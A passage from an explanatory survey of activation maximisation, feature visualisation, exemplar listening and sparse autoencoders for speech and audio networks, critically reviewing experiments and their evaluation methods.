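Without the decoder, the search nearly always succeeded on the classifier it targeted, but it succeeded on the other classifier only 7.6% of the time, not far above the 2.9% expected from guessing among 35 words. The changes looked like bright cells scattered at random. With the decoder, the search produced horizontal stripes that resembled formants, and the second classifier gave the same label as the first about two-thirds of the time. For comparison, a network of this design labels about 83% of real recordings correctly.

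The 96.8% reflects which inputs the classifier accepts, and these include a huge number of spectrograms that contain no recognisable speech. But this classifier had no class for noise or silence, so it had to choose a word for every input. A spotter with those classes and a strict threshold would probably accept fewer such spectrograms. Both classifiers also scored spectrograms rather than finished sounds, and some of these spectrograms probably match no sound that a microphone could pick up.

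The group also tried to use the method for debugging. They took recordings that the classifier had got wrong, maximised each one towards its correct word, and plotted the codes before and after with t-SNE, which flattens points with many dimensions into a two-dimensional map. Codes for the same command moved in the same direction even when the speakers differed, and codes from one speaker moved apart. Soomro and colleagues took this as strong evidence that differences between speakers had caused many of the errors. That inference seems weak, because the search pushes every code towards its labelled word, so codes for the same word would move together whatever had caused the original mistakes. Counting the errors for each speaker would have been a more direct test.

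### What the listeners rated

The group recruited listeners through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five people rated how clear and audible each recording was, from 1 ("bad", completely unclear speech) to 5 ("excellent"), giving 3,150 ratings. Even real recordings scored only about 4 after passing through the vocoder, so that was the effective maximum.

The threshold of 1.5 is low. Each word's average rests on about fifteen ratings, so eight "poor" and seven "bad" ratings are enough to exceed it. The result therefore means that listeners often heard something like speech, however unclear, in 23 of the 35 words. The decoder did not help with "backward" and "forward", two of the longest words, which the paper names as exceptions.

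A bigger problem is that the listeners saw the word before they rated the recording. Someone who has just read "left" may well hear it in a vague syllable. The ratings therefore measure how clear a sound seems to a person who already knows the intended word, not how many listeners would have recognised it. Asking people to write down what they heard would have measured recognition.

The listeners also heard only sounds for which the maximisation had succeeded, which the paper defines as both classifiers giving the target word. If that definition applied here, the sounds made without the decoder came from the 7.6% that the second classifier also labelled as the target word, and they still scored close to the bottom of the scale.

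When searches started from real recordings, listeners rated the sounds made without the decoder higher than those made with it (3.58 against 2.97), unlike in the other comparisons. A search without the decoder can raise the classifier's score by changing a few spectrogram cells and leaving the rest of the recording alone, so the listeners were mostly rating the original speaker. With the decoder, the recording first has to pass through the autoencoder, which smooths it and adds artefacts.

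### How much of the speech comes from the decoder

The decoder had learned from thousands of spoken commands, so it may produce something speech-like from almost any code. If so, the formant-like stripes are weak evidence about the classifier. The listening test did not include recordings decoded from random codes without maximisation. These would have been a useful control, showing whether such recordings scored lower with the same listeners.

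The second classifier's predictions partly address this objection. The decoder can explain why the results sound like speech, but it receives no information about the target word. The starting codes are random, so only the first classifier's gradient distinguishes a search for "left" from a search for "two". If the decoder alone had determined the results, the second classifier would have identified the target word about 3% of the time, but it did so 67.5% of the time. The first classifier therefore steered the search towards patterns that distinguish one word from another, and a network with different weights uses those patterns too.

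Agreement between the two classifiers is limited evidence because they had the same design and training data, so they could well have learned the same shortcuts. If both relied on the hiss of "yes", they would accept a decoded sound with a mumbled vowel and a clear hiss, even though a person might not hear "yes" at all. The second classifier rules out patterns that depend on chance effects in one network's training, but not patterns that depend on the dataset. A speech recogniser trained on other recordings would provide a stricter test.

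Image researchers have the same worry about strong priors, and Nguyen and colleagues discuss it and report a test. They trained an image classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised it through a generator trained on normal photographs. The synthesised images had the swapped colours, so the prior had not forced them back to normal. A similar test for speech could train a word classifier on reversed recordings and keep a decoder trained on ordinary ones. If the synthesised words came out reversed, the decoder would clearly be allowing the output to reflect what the classifier had learned. If they came out as ordinary words or indistinct noise, one would trust the decoder less.

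### "Up", "tree" and "go"

The 67.5% is an average over words with very different results. For most words, the second classifier's average score for the target was between 0.12 and 0.92. For "up", "tree" and "go", the sounds drifted to other words.

The drift in these three words may come from their similarity to other words, since "tree" sounds like "three" and "go" like "no", but it could have other causes. The dataset has less than half as many recordings of "tree" as of "three", so the decoder may be bad at producing "tree". The search failed on the first classifier 7.9% of the time, and three words make up 8.6% of the 35, so most of those failures could even belong to these three words. Or the first classifier may have classified the sounds as "tree" while the second did not, because its boundary between "tree" and "three" is slightly different.

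The result is a reason to test these words with real recordings, but it doesn't show that either classifier confuses real utterances of them, let alone that people would. Listeners who didn't know the target word could help separate the explanations. If they heard "three" in a sound that the first classifier had labelled "tree", that classifier's "tree" class would include sounds that people call "three". If they heard "tree", the second classifier would have mislabelled the sound.

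For pairs like this, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a more targeted search that maximises one class's score while minimising the other's. For speech, the objective would be h("tree") − h("three"), and the result should emphasise the start of the word, where the two differ. If it emphasised something else, such as background noise, that would be a reason to check the data for flaws.

### Later experiments on audio

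A few months before the Finnish paper appeared, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, had tried a similar method on music. Their classifier takes a mel spectrogram of 1.6 seconds and decides whether someone is singing. As a prior they used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to produce spectrograms that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They searched for the generator input z that maximises

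a(G(z)) + λ log p(z),

where a is the classifier's activation, p(z) is the probability of that input under the distribution used in training the generator, and λ sets the weight of the prior. They had to maximise the raw score, since the final probability reached 0 or 1 within a few steps and the gradient vanished.

Two things in this work would have improved the speech experiment. One is a rule for choosing the settings of the search. With a high step size and many steps, the activation climbed as far as 78, and the spectrograms had peak energies about ten times those of real music. To avoid this, the group compared 50 synthesised examples with the 50 real excerpts that excited the classifier most, using the distance

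D = (μᵣ − μ₉)² + (sᵣ − s₉)²,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and the subscripts r and 9 stand for real and generated examples. The best examples are then those that excite the network about as strongly, and as variably, as its favourite real ones. Among 27 combinations of settings, D ranged from 1.7 to 1,558, and the spectrograms with the lowest value did look the most realistic.

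The other improvement is a control for the prior. From each random starting point, Mishra and colleagues searched for inputs that maximised the activation and inputs that minimised it. One example began with an activation of −0.5, which the search raised to 5.83 or lowered to −6.23. The maximised versions had stronger harmonics, little energy below the range of the human voice and few drum hits. The minimised versions had more bass and more drums. The generator and the starting point were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the classifier. What the group heard in informal listening matched what they saw, but they left a proper listening test for later.

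Other researchers have since applied activation maximisation to networks with different tasks. Nustede and Anemueller (2023), in *Exploring Visualization Techniques for Interpretable Learning in Speech Enhancement Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it, with a regulariser, to a U-Net that removes noise from speech. A U-Net compresses a spectrogram in stages and then expands it again. They found that the filters in the compressing half separate the sound into distinct acoustic features, and that the expanding half combines sparse features into a cleaned spectrogram. This describes the hidden layers of a speech network, which the Finnish group did not visualise, but it cannot show what a network accepts as a word, because an enhancement network does not choose between words. The study of mouse calls, *Enhancing the analysis of murine neonatal ultrasonic vocalizations*, also visualised hidden layers.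 It started from random noise and changed only the spectrogram, while holding a second input, a time value, at its average.

### Recognisable images and independent judges

For both audio and images, the search produces what looks like noise until a prior is added. The gap between the targeted network's results and an independent judge's also appears in image work, where the judges have been more independent.

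*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared several methods of synthesising images from ResNet50, a standard image classifier. It tested whether the images were recognised by ResNet50 itself and by CLIP, a network trained on different data to match images with written descriptions. ResNet50 correctly classified every image made with an earlier method, DeepInversion, but CLIP recognised only 29.9% of them. With MACO, the method from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), ResNet50 recognised 29.4% of the images and CLIP 12.9%. With VITAL's own method, ResNet50 recognised 99.9% and CLIP 66.6%. CLIP recognised 69.1% of real photographs.

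VITAL gets these results by matching activations to those of real images rather than maximising them. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to real images of a class, then adjusts a new image until its activations have the same distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both sets of activations and penalises the squared differences between values of equal rank. A pattern repeated all over the image would produce too many high values, so the method discourages the repetition common in older visualisations.

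However, an image that matches real examples may contain things the network doesn't need. Görgün and colleagues found that a visualisation of an animal's ear could include background, because the two occur together in photographs. For hidden units, they therefore weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. A spectrogram built to match real examples of "yes" would probably have a clear vowel and a clear s, even if the network relied only on the s. It would be easier to recognise than the Finnish group's sounds but might reveal less about what the decision depends on.

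The 58-person study of VITAL also addressed the problem of showing participants the label. In one task, participants saw a class name and rated how well an image matched it, which the paper notes is the task with the largest built-in bias. In another, they saw only the image and described it in their own words. A text-comparison program then scored how closely each description matched the true class. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The Finnish listening test corresponds to the first task.

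### Whether synthetic images help people predict a network

An image can be easy to recognise without helping people understand the network much. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people images that strongly excite part of a network and images that hardly excite it, then asked which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

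This first experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. The task was also about as easy as it could be, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. For a keyword spotter, the equivalent would be asking participants whether "yes" or a slammed door gets the higher "yes" score, which would be easier than telling "yes" from "yet".

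The main advantage of synthetic images is supposed to be that they separate what excites the unit from whatever merely appears beside it in photographs, and their supporters could object that the test missed this. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph that strongly excites a unit, each with a plain square covering a different place, and asked people which version would excite the unit more. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, since guessing that the main object matters often works. Synthetic images raised this to 68%, and real photographs and other references raised it to 66% or 67%. A simple rule of choosing the version that left the main object visible reached 63%.

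Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than real ones, even on the task that should have suited them best. In an equivalent test with sound, people would hear synthesised examples of "yes", then judge whether silencing the vowel or the s of a real recording would lower the classifier's score more. The image results don't show how well people would do. They might do worse, because they can't compare two sounds side by side as they can two pictures, or better, because a spoken word has only a few parts to choose from.

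Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes synthetic images in the same way as real ones. They first built networks designed to produce misleading visualisations. In one, a small added circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress, which is easy because the search starts from noise. One unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but during visualisation the circuit replaces its signal with that of a doughnut unit, so anyone who visualises the feather unit sees a doughnut. Accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

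Nobody would expect such a circuit in an ordinary keyword spotter, but the group found a milder version of the same effect in an unmodified image network. In each layer, they compared the activations from a synthetic image of a class with those from real images of that class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic image was about as unlike the real images as images of unrelated classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore produce the right output through intermediate activations that differ from those of real images.

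This check would be simple to run on synthesised speech and more informative than a second classifier's final answer. One would feed a synthesised "yes", several real ones and some other words to the same spotter and compare their activations layer by layer. The decoder should help because it keeps the search close to speech, but it would take an experiment to tell whether it helps enough.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation f(x) varies between f_min and f_max, and one knows both values and an input that produces each. Guessing the midpoint for every other input is never wrong by more than

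(f_max − f_min)/2.

Their theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting those two inputs can guarantee a smaller error. For any network, there is another with the same two extreme inputs that behaves differently elsewhere. If a perfect synthetic "yes" scores 1 and some other sound scores 0, "yet" could still score anything in between. Confidence in a particular visualisation therefore has to come from other evidence, though the theorem doesn't imply that the visualisation is misleading. The group recommends using visualisations alongside real examples, to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it.

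Two of the cases that Nguyen and colleagues describe show how a synthesised input can suggest a hypothesis, which a test on real data can then support. In one, researchers synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", but the images showed branches without birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. In the other case, videos synthesised for an activity-recognition network looked like unrelated frames, which suggested that the network ignored their order. Shuffling the frames of real videos hardly affected its answers. A similar experiment on a keyword spotter might start with a synthesised "yes" whose sounds are in the wrong order, then test the network on real recordings with their sounds rearranged.

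### The debate in 2025 and 2026

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, casts some doubt on how earlier studies measured understanding. It repeated the task of choosing between two photographs, but replaced the examples that strongly excite the unit with ones from the middle of its activation range, which should have given people almost no information. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. They could work out the answer by elimination, using the examples that hardly excite the unit.

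The 82% and 92% in Borowski and colleagues are therefore probably somewhat too high, but real photographs still have the advantage. They also did better in versions of the study that showed only strongly exciting examples, where this kind of elimination is impossible.

Instead of using the old task, Colin and colleagues asked people either to click where a feature would respond in a new image or to describe the feature in words. They analysed answers from 377 people about six image networks. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine real ones and heatmaps together, so the study can't show how much the synthetic image contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to performance. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a widely used image network, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on how to describe them. Ratings of how clear a synthesised word sounds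 could be misleading in the same way.

Features that respond to a small, definite part of an image were the easiest to understand. Speech features might be easy to understand for the same reason, since the hiss of an s, for example, has a definite place in both time and frequency, and a unit could respond only to that.

Some recent work on audio uses sparse autoencoders instead of synthesising extreme inputs. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links such features in audio generators to measurable acoustic properties, and *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) lists similar work on speech networks and on a music generator. This approach avoids unnatural inputs, but the description of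 a feature depends on which acoustic properties the researchers chose to measure.

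## Optimising the waveform directly

A synthesised spectrogram needs a vocoder before anyone can hear it. Optimising the waveform's samples directly avoids this step. Any list of samples is a sound, so its spectrogram is always consistent, and people hear exactly what the network scored, apart from rounding.

For this to work, the gradient has to reach the samples. Some networks take raw audio as input, which makes this easy. Most keyword spotters take a mel spectrogram, but a program can differentiate every step of that conversion too. Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion*, built such a front end for a speech recogniser. The Fourier transform and the pooling into bands are both multiplications by fixed matrices. The magnitude is the awkward step, because it has no gradient at zero, so they replaced it with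 a smooth approximation:

|X| ≈ √(ε + Re(X)² + Im(X)²), with ε = 0.001.

If M is the log-mel spectrogram, h the score and J the matrix of derivatives of M with respect to the samples, the gradient at the samples is

∂h/∂x = Jᵀ ∂h/∂M.

A waveform can change in thousands of independent directions without affecting its mel spectrogram. The gradient is zero along these directions, so it does not move the waveform away from its starting noise along them. A word found this way might sound whispered even if its mel spectrogram were perfect, because the gradient does little to push the noise towards the regular pulses of a voice.

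Chorowski and colleagues also tried optimising an ordinary spectrogram and converting it to a waveform with Griffin-Lim, which reconstructs the phase. They got the best results when they used that waveform as a starting point and continued optimising its samples directly.

### Filters tuned to frequencies

In *Audio Deepdream* (2016), Ardila, Resnick and colleagues made an early attempt to optimise raw audio. The paper is named after a program that exaggerates the patterns an image network finds in a picture. Their network took 30 seconds of music and predicted 100 numbers that summarise which listeners play the track. They started from noise or silence and optimised the sound to activate a chosen part of the network, while penalising the first layer's total activity and abrupt changes between neighbouring frames. The results were neither musical nor pure noise, which they attributed to the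 first layer's noisy learned filters.

Those filters were 50 milliseconds long. A filter of that length matches a tone only at a particular phase, so a network needs several versions of it to recognise the tone regardless of when it starts. Lee, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures*, used SampleCNN, which stacks many filters only two or three samples long. They trained it separately on music, on traffic and warning sounds, and on speech from the first version of Speech Commands. The speech task used the usual twelve classes, so the network did the same job as a keyword spotter. It reached 84% accuracy, and an improved design reached 86%, compared with 88% for the best result at the time in a public competition on the data.

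To visualise a filter, Lee and colleagues started from 729 samples of random noise and used gradient ascent to maximise the filter's activation. They chose 729 (3⁶) because six layers that each shorten the signal threefold reduce that many samples to a single value. They then plotted the spectrum of each result and sorted the filters by the frequency at which the spectrum peaked.

The peaks followed a roughly logarithmic scale, much like the mel bands that engineers design by hand, although the network had learned this scale in training rather than having it built in. More filters responded to low frequencies in the music network than in the speech network, and the traffic network had the simplest patterns. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms*, which introduced SampleCNN earlier in 2017, found only three distinct bands in the first layer,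 as one would expect from filters three samples long.

These plots explain little about how the network recognises a word. At 16,000 samples a second, 729 samples last 46 milliseconds, about long enough for part of a vowel. That is too short to contain the y, e and s of "yes", and a spectrum wouldn't show their order anyway. The study visualised filters inside the network rather than the "yes" output, and presented the results as pictures, not sounds.

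In *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification*, Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues (2022) found a similar progression in a network that identifies speakers from raw audio. First-layer filters matched single frequency bands, while fourth-layer filters matched broader and more complex patterns. They also tested one first-layer filter by feeding the network pure tones of different frequencies. The filter responded mainly around one frequency, with small spikes at harmonically related ones. A test with pure tones needs no optimisation or prior, so it is a useful check on a synthesised result, at least for the early layers. In a thesis on making such networks' features audible, Yadav (2021) observes that most studies of raw-waveform networks stop at the frequency response of the first layer.

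### Babble from a speech recogniser

Chorowski and colleagues produced sounds that were much more like speech. Their recogniser transcribed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* letter by letter, with a word error rate of 7.8%. But they optimised a new waveform to match statistics of the recogniser's activations on real speech, rather than to maximise any unit.

The statistics are correlations between filters, averaged over time:

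G_ijkl = (1/T) Σₜ C_tik C_tjl,

where C_tik is the activation of filter k at time t and frequency i. The image method they adapted averages over both axes of the picture. They averaged over time alone, because the texture of speech is much the same from one moment to the next but differs between low and high frequencies. G therefore records which filters are active together and in which frequency bands, but not when.

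Matching only the first layer produced audio with the speaker's pitch and harmonics, but it was uniform in time and words were hard to make out. Matching the first six layers produced babble that was unintelligible but had audible word boundaries. A unit in a deeper layer responds to a stretch of tens of frames, so its correlations preserve some of the order of sounds within that stretch. The method worked even with a single second of Polish as the source. It was slow, needing several thousand steps, and the sound quality was fairly low.

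An untrained network with the same design did not produce usable speech textures, although other researchers have made image textures with random weights. This suggests that the babble depends on something the recogniser learned. But the target statistics came from real recordings, which account for a large part of the resemblance to speech. The babble shows that the recogniser's layers preserve much of the character of speech, but not which sounds would activate them most or which sounds the recogniser would transcribe as "yes".

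### The wav2vec 2.0 experiment

A blog post, *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), tried true activation maximisation on wav2vec 2.0, a speech network from Facebook. The network's convolutional layers shorten the waveform, and a 12-layer transformer then relates each moment to the rest of the recording and outputs 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds. The network learned from 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech by predicting hidden stretches from their surroundings, so it has no output for "yes" or any other word, and the experiment could only target its internal units.

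The post adapts a recipe from image work. Each input is made as follows.

1. Draw a random number for every frequency in the clip.
2. Divide each number by its frequency, so that high frequencies start out weak.
3. Apply an inverse Fourier transform to get a waveform.
4. Shift the waveform slightly in time and add a little noise.

The network then processes the waveform, and the gradient adjusts the numbers from step 1. The objective rewards activation in one unit at one moment, penalises activation in its neighbours, and rewards silence at all other times. Without the penalty on neighbours, the search could settle on a sound that activates most of the layer at once.

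For units in the early layers of the transformer, the results sounded "faintly speech-like", and the post suggests they might represent phonemes or aspects of phonemes. Another version of the search raised one unit's activation throughout the clip, which produced chaotic sounds with repeating features, some of them eerily or comically human. None of the sounds was a complete word, and the post lists generating one as an idea for later.

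These are the impressions of one person who knew the network had been trained on speech, and nobody compared the sounds with those from an untrained network. However, the four steps contain no information about speech beyond the weaker high frequencies, so a prior contributes little to the sounds. A faint resemblance to a voice is therefore more interesting here than a clear one would be with a decoder trained on speech.

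### Optimising in the frequency domain

The second step of the recipe has a large effect on the search. If X is the strength of a component at frequency f and z is the number that the search adjusts, then X = z/f. With plain gradient ascent and step size α, the change in X is

ΔX = (α/f²) ∂h/∂X,

because one factor of 1/f comes from the gradient and the other from converting z back into X. For equal gradients, a component at 6,000 Hz grows 400 times more slowly than one at 300 Hz. This suppresses high-pitched noise, but it also slows down the s of "yes".

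*Feature Visualization* explains why such scaling is still gentler than a blur. It changes the route the search takes but not which inputs are maxima, so high frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps favouring them. The article justifies the scaling by noting that neighbouring pixels in photographs are related in much the same way everywhere in the frame. In audio, the relation between neighbouring samples changes within a word. At 16,000 samples a second, neighbouring samples of a 500 Hz tone have a correlation of 0.98, but at 6,000 Hz, in the range of the s, the correlation is −0.71, so a single scaling for the whole clip has to suit both the vowel and the hiss.

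Even for images, the recipe fails on large modern networks, including transformers, however many random transformations one adds, according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*. The images it produced had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The paper's alternative, MACO, fixes the strength of every frequency at its average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases. People recognise objects in pictures mainly by phase, so the search still has plenty of freedom. Researchers still use the original recipe on older networks. For example, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) ran it for 2,500 steps on an image network from 2015 to predict what excites parts of the brain.

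MACO could in principle produce words, even though a keyword spotter's front end discards phase. The front end discards the phase within each short frame, while MACO would adjust the phase over the whole clip, which determines when each frequency occurs. For example, a recording of "yes" and the same recording played backwards contain every frequency at the same strength and differ only in phase. MACO's fixed frequency strengths would be a problem, though. If they came from average speech, a synthesised "no" would have to contain as much high-frequency energy as a synthesised "yes".

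### Small changes with large effects

Working on the waveform leaves the biggest problem of activation maximisation unsolved, and may make it worse. Suppose the search changes every sample by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient g. To a first approximation the score rises by

Δh ≈ ε Σ |gᵢ|,

a sum of 16,000 terms that all help. Random noise of the same loudness has random signs, so most of its contributions cancel. The optimised change can move the score up to √16,000, or about 126, times as far as typical random noise. The search can therefore make a large difference to the network with a change that people barely hear.

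Herrmann's *Immersions*, a 2019 system for live performance, repeatedly alters a four-second loop of music to excite a chosen region of a network, and the audience hears the loop change. Herrmann reports that the search can excite the region with changes that people can't perceive, which would be useless on stage. To prevent this, the system shifts the sound in time, changes its pitch slightly, masks random regions of the network's time-frequency input, adds noise to the gradient and removes noise from the sound. Only fairly robust changes survive all this, and they are more likely to be audible. Adversarial training, which changes the network instead, is another option.

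Optimising a waveform directly can also add artificial tones. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the high-frequency noise in synthesised images to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. In a waveform, a regular pattern like this is heard as a tone. A layer that pools samples in threes can add a whistle at 5,333 Hz, and wav2vec 2.0, which produces one output for every 320 samples, can add a buzz at 50 Hz. Random shifts in time should help, because the pattern then falls in a different place at each step.

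### Generative audio models as priors

Searching through a decoder also works for waveforms if the decoder outputs samples instead of a spectrogram. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) compared this approach with direct optimisation, though their target was a network that rates speech quality from 1 to 5, not a keyword spotter. They searched over raw samples, over a mel spectrogram that the neural vocoder HiFi-GAN converted into a waveform, and over the internal codes of EnCodec, a network that compresses audio.

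In one experiment, Huang and Toda tried to ruin 30 good recordings without lowering the network's rating. All three methods succeeded. On raw samples, the first step buried the recording in white noise and the rating fell sharply, but the search then adjusted the noise until the rating recovered. With HiFi-GAN and EnCodec, the sound deteriorated gradually while the rating stayed high. Huang and Toda suggest that these two networks keep the search close to speech, though they call this only a hypothesis. The optimiser, Adam, probably also contributed to the white noise, because its first step moves every sample by about the chosen step size, here 0.01, however small the gradient is.

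The success of all three methods is a warning for feature visualisation. A speech-trained decoder made the search path smoother, but the search still found badly degraded sounds that the network rated highly. A keyword spotter could also accept similar sounds, and a prior would not necessarily keep the search away from them.

The second experiment was the opposite, an attempt to lower the network's rating while keeping the recording good. Fourteen people rated ten samples of each kind. The table gives the results for the settings that lowered the network's rating most.

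| Version of the recording | Network's rating | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Optimised raw samples | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Optimised mel spectrogram with HiFi-GAN | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| Optimised EnCodec codes | 1.36 | 3.11 |

EnCodec produced the largest disagreement between the network and the listeners, but the listeners noticed the damage every time. This is partly because the task was to judge speech quality, which almost any audible noise lowers. People can recognise a word through a lot of noise, so it should be easier to change a keyword spotter's answer without changing the word people hear. Huang and Toda mention earlier attacks on speech recognisers that did this with barely perceptible changes.

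Larger generative models are now available too. *Direct Conditioning of Audio Diffusion Transformers on fMRI Reveals Cortical Contributions* (2026) uses one of them, Stable Audio, to reconstruct sounds from brain scans. The paper trains only the layers through which the scan steers the model, and takes the good results as a sign that the model has kept what it learned about sound. A keyword spotter's gradient could steer such a model in place of a scan. The result would almost certainly sound realistic, but a model that strong might produce a clear "yes" from a weak signal in the gradient.

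EnCodec may be a better choice than HiFi-GAN here. HiFi-GAN was trained on clean speech, and Huang and Toda point out that it might turn even a wildly altered spectrogram into clean speech. EnCodec's training data also included music, noisy speech and general audio, so its decoder can produce a slammed door or a guitar as readily as a voice. If a search through EnCodec started from noise and ended in a spoken "yes", we could attribute more of that result to the spotter than we could with HiFi-GAN.

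## Recorded sounds that most excite a unit

Every sound synthesised so far depends partly on a prior, a starting point or a vocoder. An older and simpler method needs none of them. A researcher runs a corpus of recordings through the network, notes how strongly a chosen unit responds to each clip, and keeps the clips that excite it most. If a(x, t) is the unit's activation at time t in clip x, the usual score of a clip is its peak,

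s(x) = max over t of a(x, t),

and the clips with the highest scores are the unit's exemplars. The researcher then plays them and listens for what they share. This is a form of sonification, which means presenting what a network responds to as sound instead of as a picture.

In image research, Borowski and colleagues found that real photographs helped people predict a unit's response more than synthetic images did, but using real examples is slower with sound.

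### Listening instead of looking

A person can see within a second or two that a grid of nine photographs all show dogs. Audio clips have to be played one after another, and by the twentieth the listener has to remember the first. Twenty half-second clips take ten seconds to play once. Listening to twenty clips for each of 73,728 features, the number that one of the studies below extracted from a single network, would take about 205 hours.

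A clip also contains more than the sound that excited the unit. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), a blog post about OpenAI's speech-transcription network, amplifies the audio around the moment of peak activation so that one phoneme stands out from the words around it. Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* repeats part of that work and adds a mel spectrogram of each clip, with a green bar marking the peak. A user can scan a page of clips by eye before playing any of them.

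Describing what the clips share is also hard. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to do this for groups of everyday sounds. The answers were unsatisfactory despite instructions and examples, probably because few people are used to describing acoustic properties, so the three researchers wrote the descriptions themselves.

Speech corpora usually come with transcripts. If the words and phonemes in each clip are known, a program can count them across the clips that most excite a unit, and the researcher can read the counts before listening to anything.

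### Phonemes and words in a speech recogniser

In 2021, a group at the University of Maryland used this shortcut on Jasper, a speech recogniser that gives a probability for every letter in each short frame of sound. Jasper's encoder has ten blocks of five convolutional layers each. For each feature (one output channel of one layer), the group found the 20 half-second segments that excited it most and listed the words and phonemes most common in them.

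Counting phonemes can show that a feature whose exemplars contain "go", "no" and "so" may be responding to the vowel they share rather than to the words themselves. The group found that features in shallow layers mostly responded to simple sounds and single phonemes, such as an o, while features in deep layers responded to words and parts of words. The average number of phonemes in each feature's most activating words also rose with depth.

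Image classifiers show a similar progression from edges to parts of objects. In both cases the architecture explains some of the progression, since each convolutional layer combines the outputs of the one before and so covers a longer stretch of sound or a larger area of the picture. A small keyword spotter may have only two or three such layers, so there is little reason to expect it to show the whole progression. This would be easy to check on Speech Commands, where every clip has a word label, although counting phonemes would require a program that aligns them with the audio.

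For many of Jasper's shallow features, nearly all the exemplars also came from speakers of one gender. The group called a feature dominated if one gender accounted for more than 90% of its clips, meaning at least 19 of the 20. This would rarely happen by chance. If the exemplars were drawn at random from a corpus in which women spoke half the clips, about one feature in 25,000 would qualify, but if men spoke 70% of the clips, about one in 130 would.

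The share of dominated features fell with depth, and the group concluded that Jasper discards information about the speaker in its deeper layers. Exemplars alone can't fully establish this, because they show only a feature's strongest responses. A deep feature with an even mix of voices among its top 20 clips might still respond less to most women than to most men.

To reduce the influence of individual voices, the group also ranked words instead of clips. The score of a word w is its average activation over the N speakers who said it:

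ā(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ a(xᵢ).

Averaging each word's score over speakers prevents one very deep voice from putting a word at the top of the list. The averaged list is better for finding which speech sound a feature responds to, but it hides any dependence on the speaker. Both lists are useful for a keyword spotter, because only the unaveraged list would show that a "yes" detector works mainly for low voices.

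### Below the top of the range

*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* found that some neurons in Whisper tiny, the smallest version of the network (39 million parameters), respond to phonemes. From 10,000 two-second clips, it collected the ones that most excited each of the first 50 neurons in one layer of the part that processes audio. It matched 37 of these neurons to speech sounds such as "m", "th" and "l". Two responded to noise and one to a microphone turning on, and the other ten have no label.

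A list of the strongest exemplars can make a neuron look simpler than it is. One neuron seemed to respond to a single phoneme, but clips from different parts of its activation range contained "sh", "ch" and "j". The post treats this as evidence that the neuron has several meanings. Sadov was less convinced, because these sounds are similar and a weaker response might just mean a poorer match to "j". Negative activations were harder to explain, because when the "m" neuron was strongly negative, the sound was often still an "m", where one would expect something unlike it.

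An image researcher can show photographs from a unit's whole range of activation in a single picture. Audio researchers have to play another set of clips for each level of activation they add, so they may be tempted to listen only to the clips that activate the unit most.

### Sparse autoencoders

In large networks, single units often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a layer represents more properties than it has units, so that a property corresponds to a combination of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. It takes a layer's activations x at one moment, for example a list of 768 numbers, and computes a much longer list of features,

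f = σ(W₁x + b₁),

where σ keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training adjusts the weights to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small. With 6,144 features of which only about 50 can be active at once, the rebuilding works well only if each feature captures a pattern that recurs in the data. The researcher can then collect exemplars for features in the same way as for units.

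*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders of this size on all 12 audio-processing layers of Whisper small and of HuBERT, a network that learned from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden stretches of it. The autoencoders learned from about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

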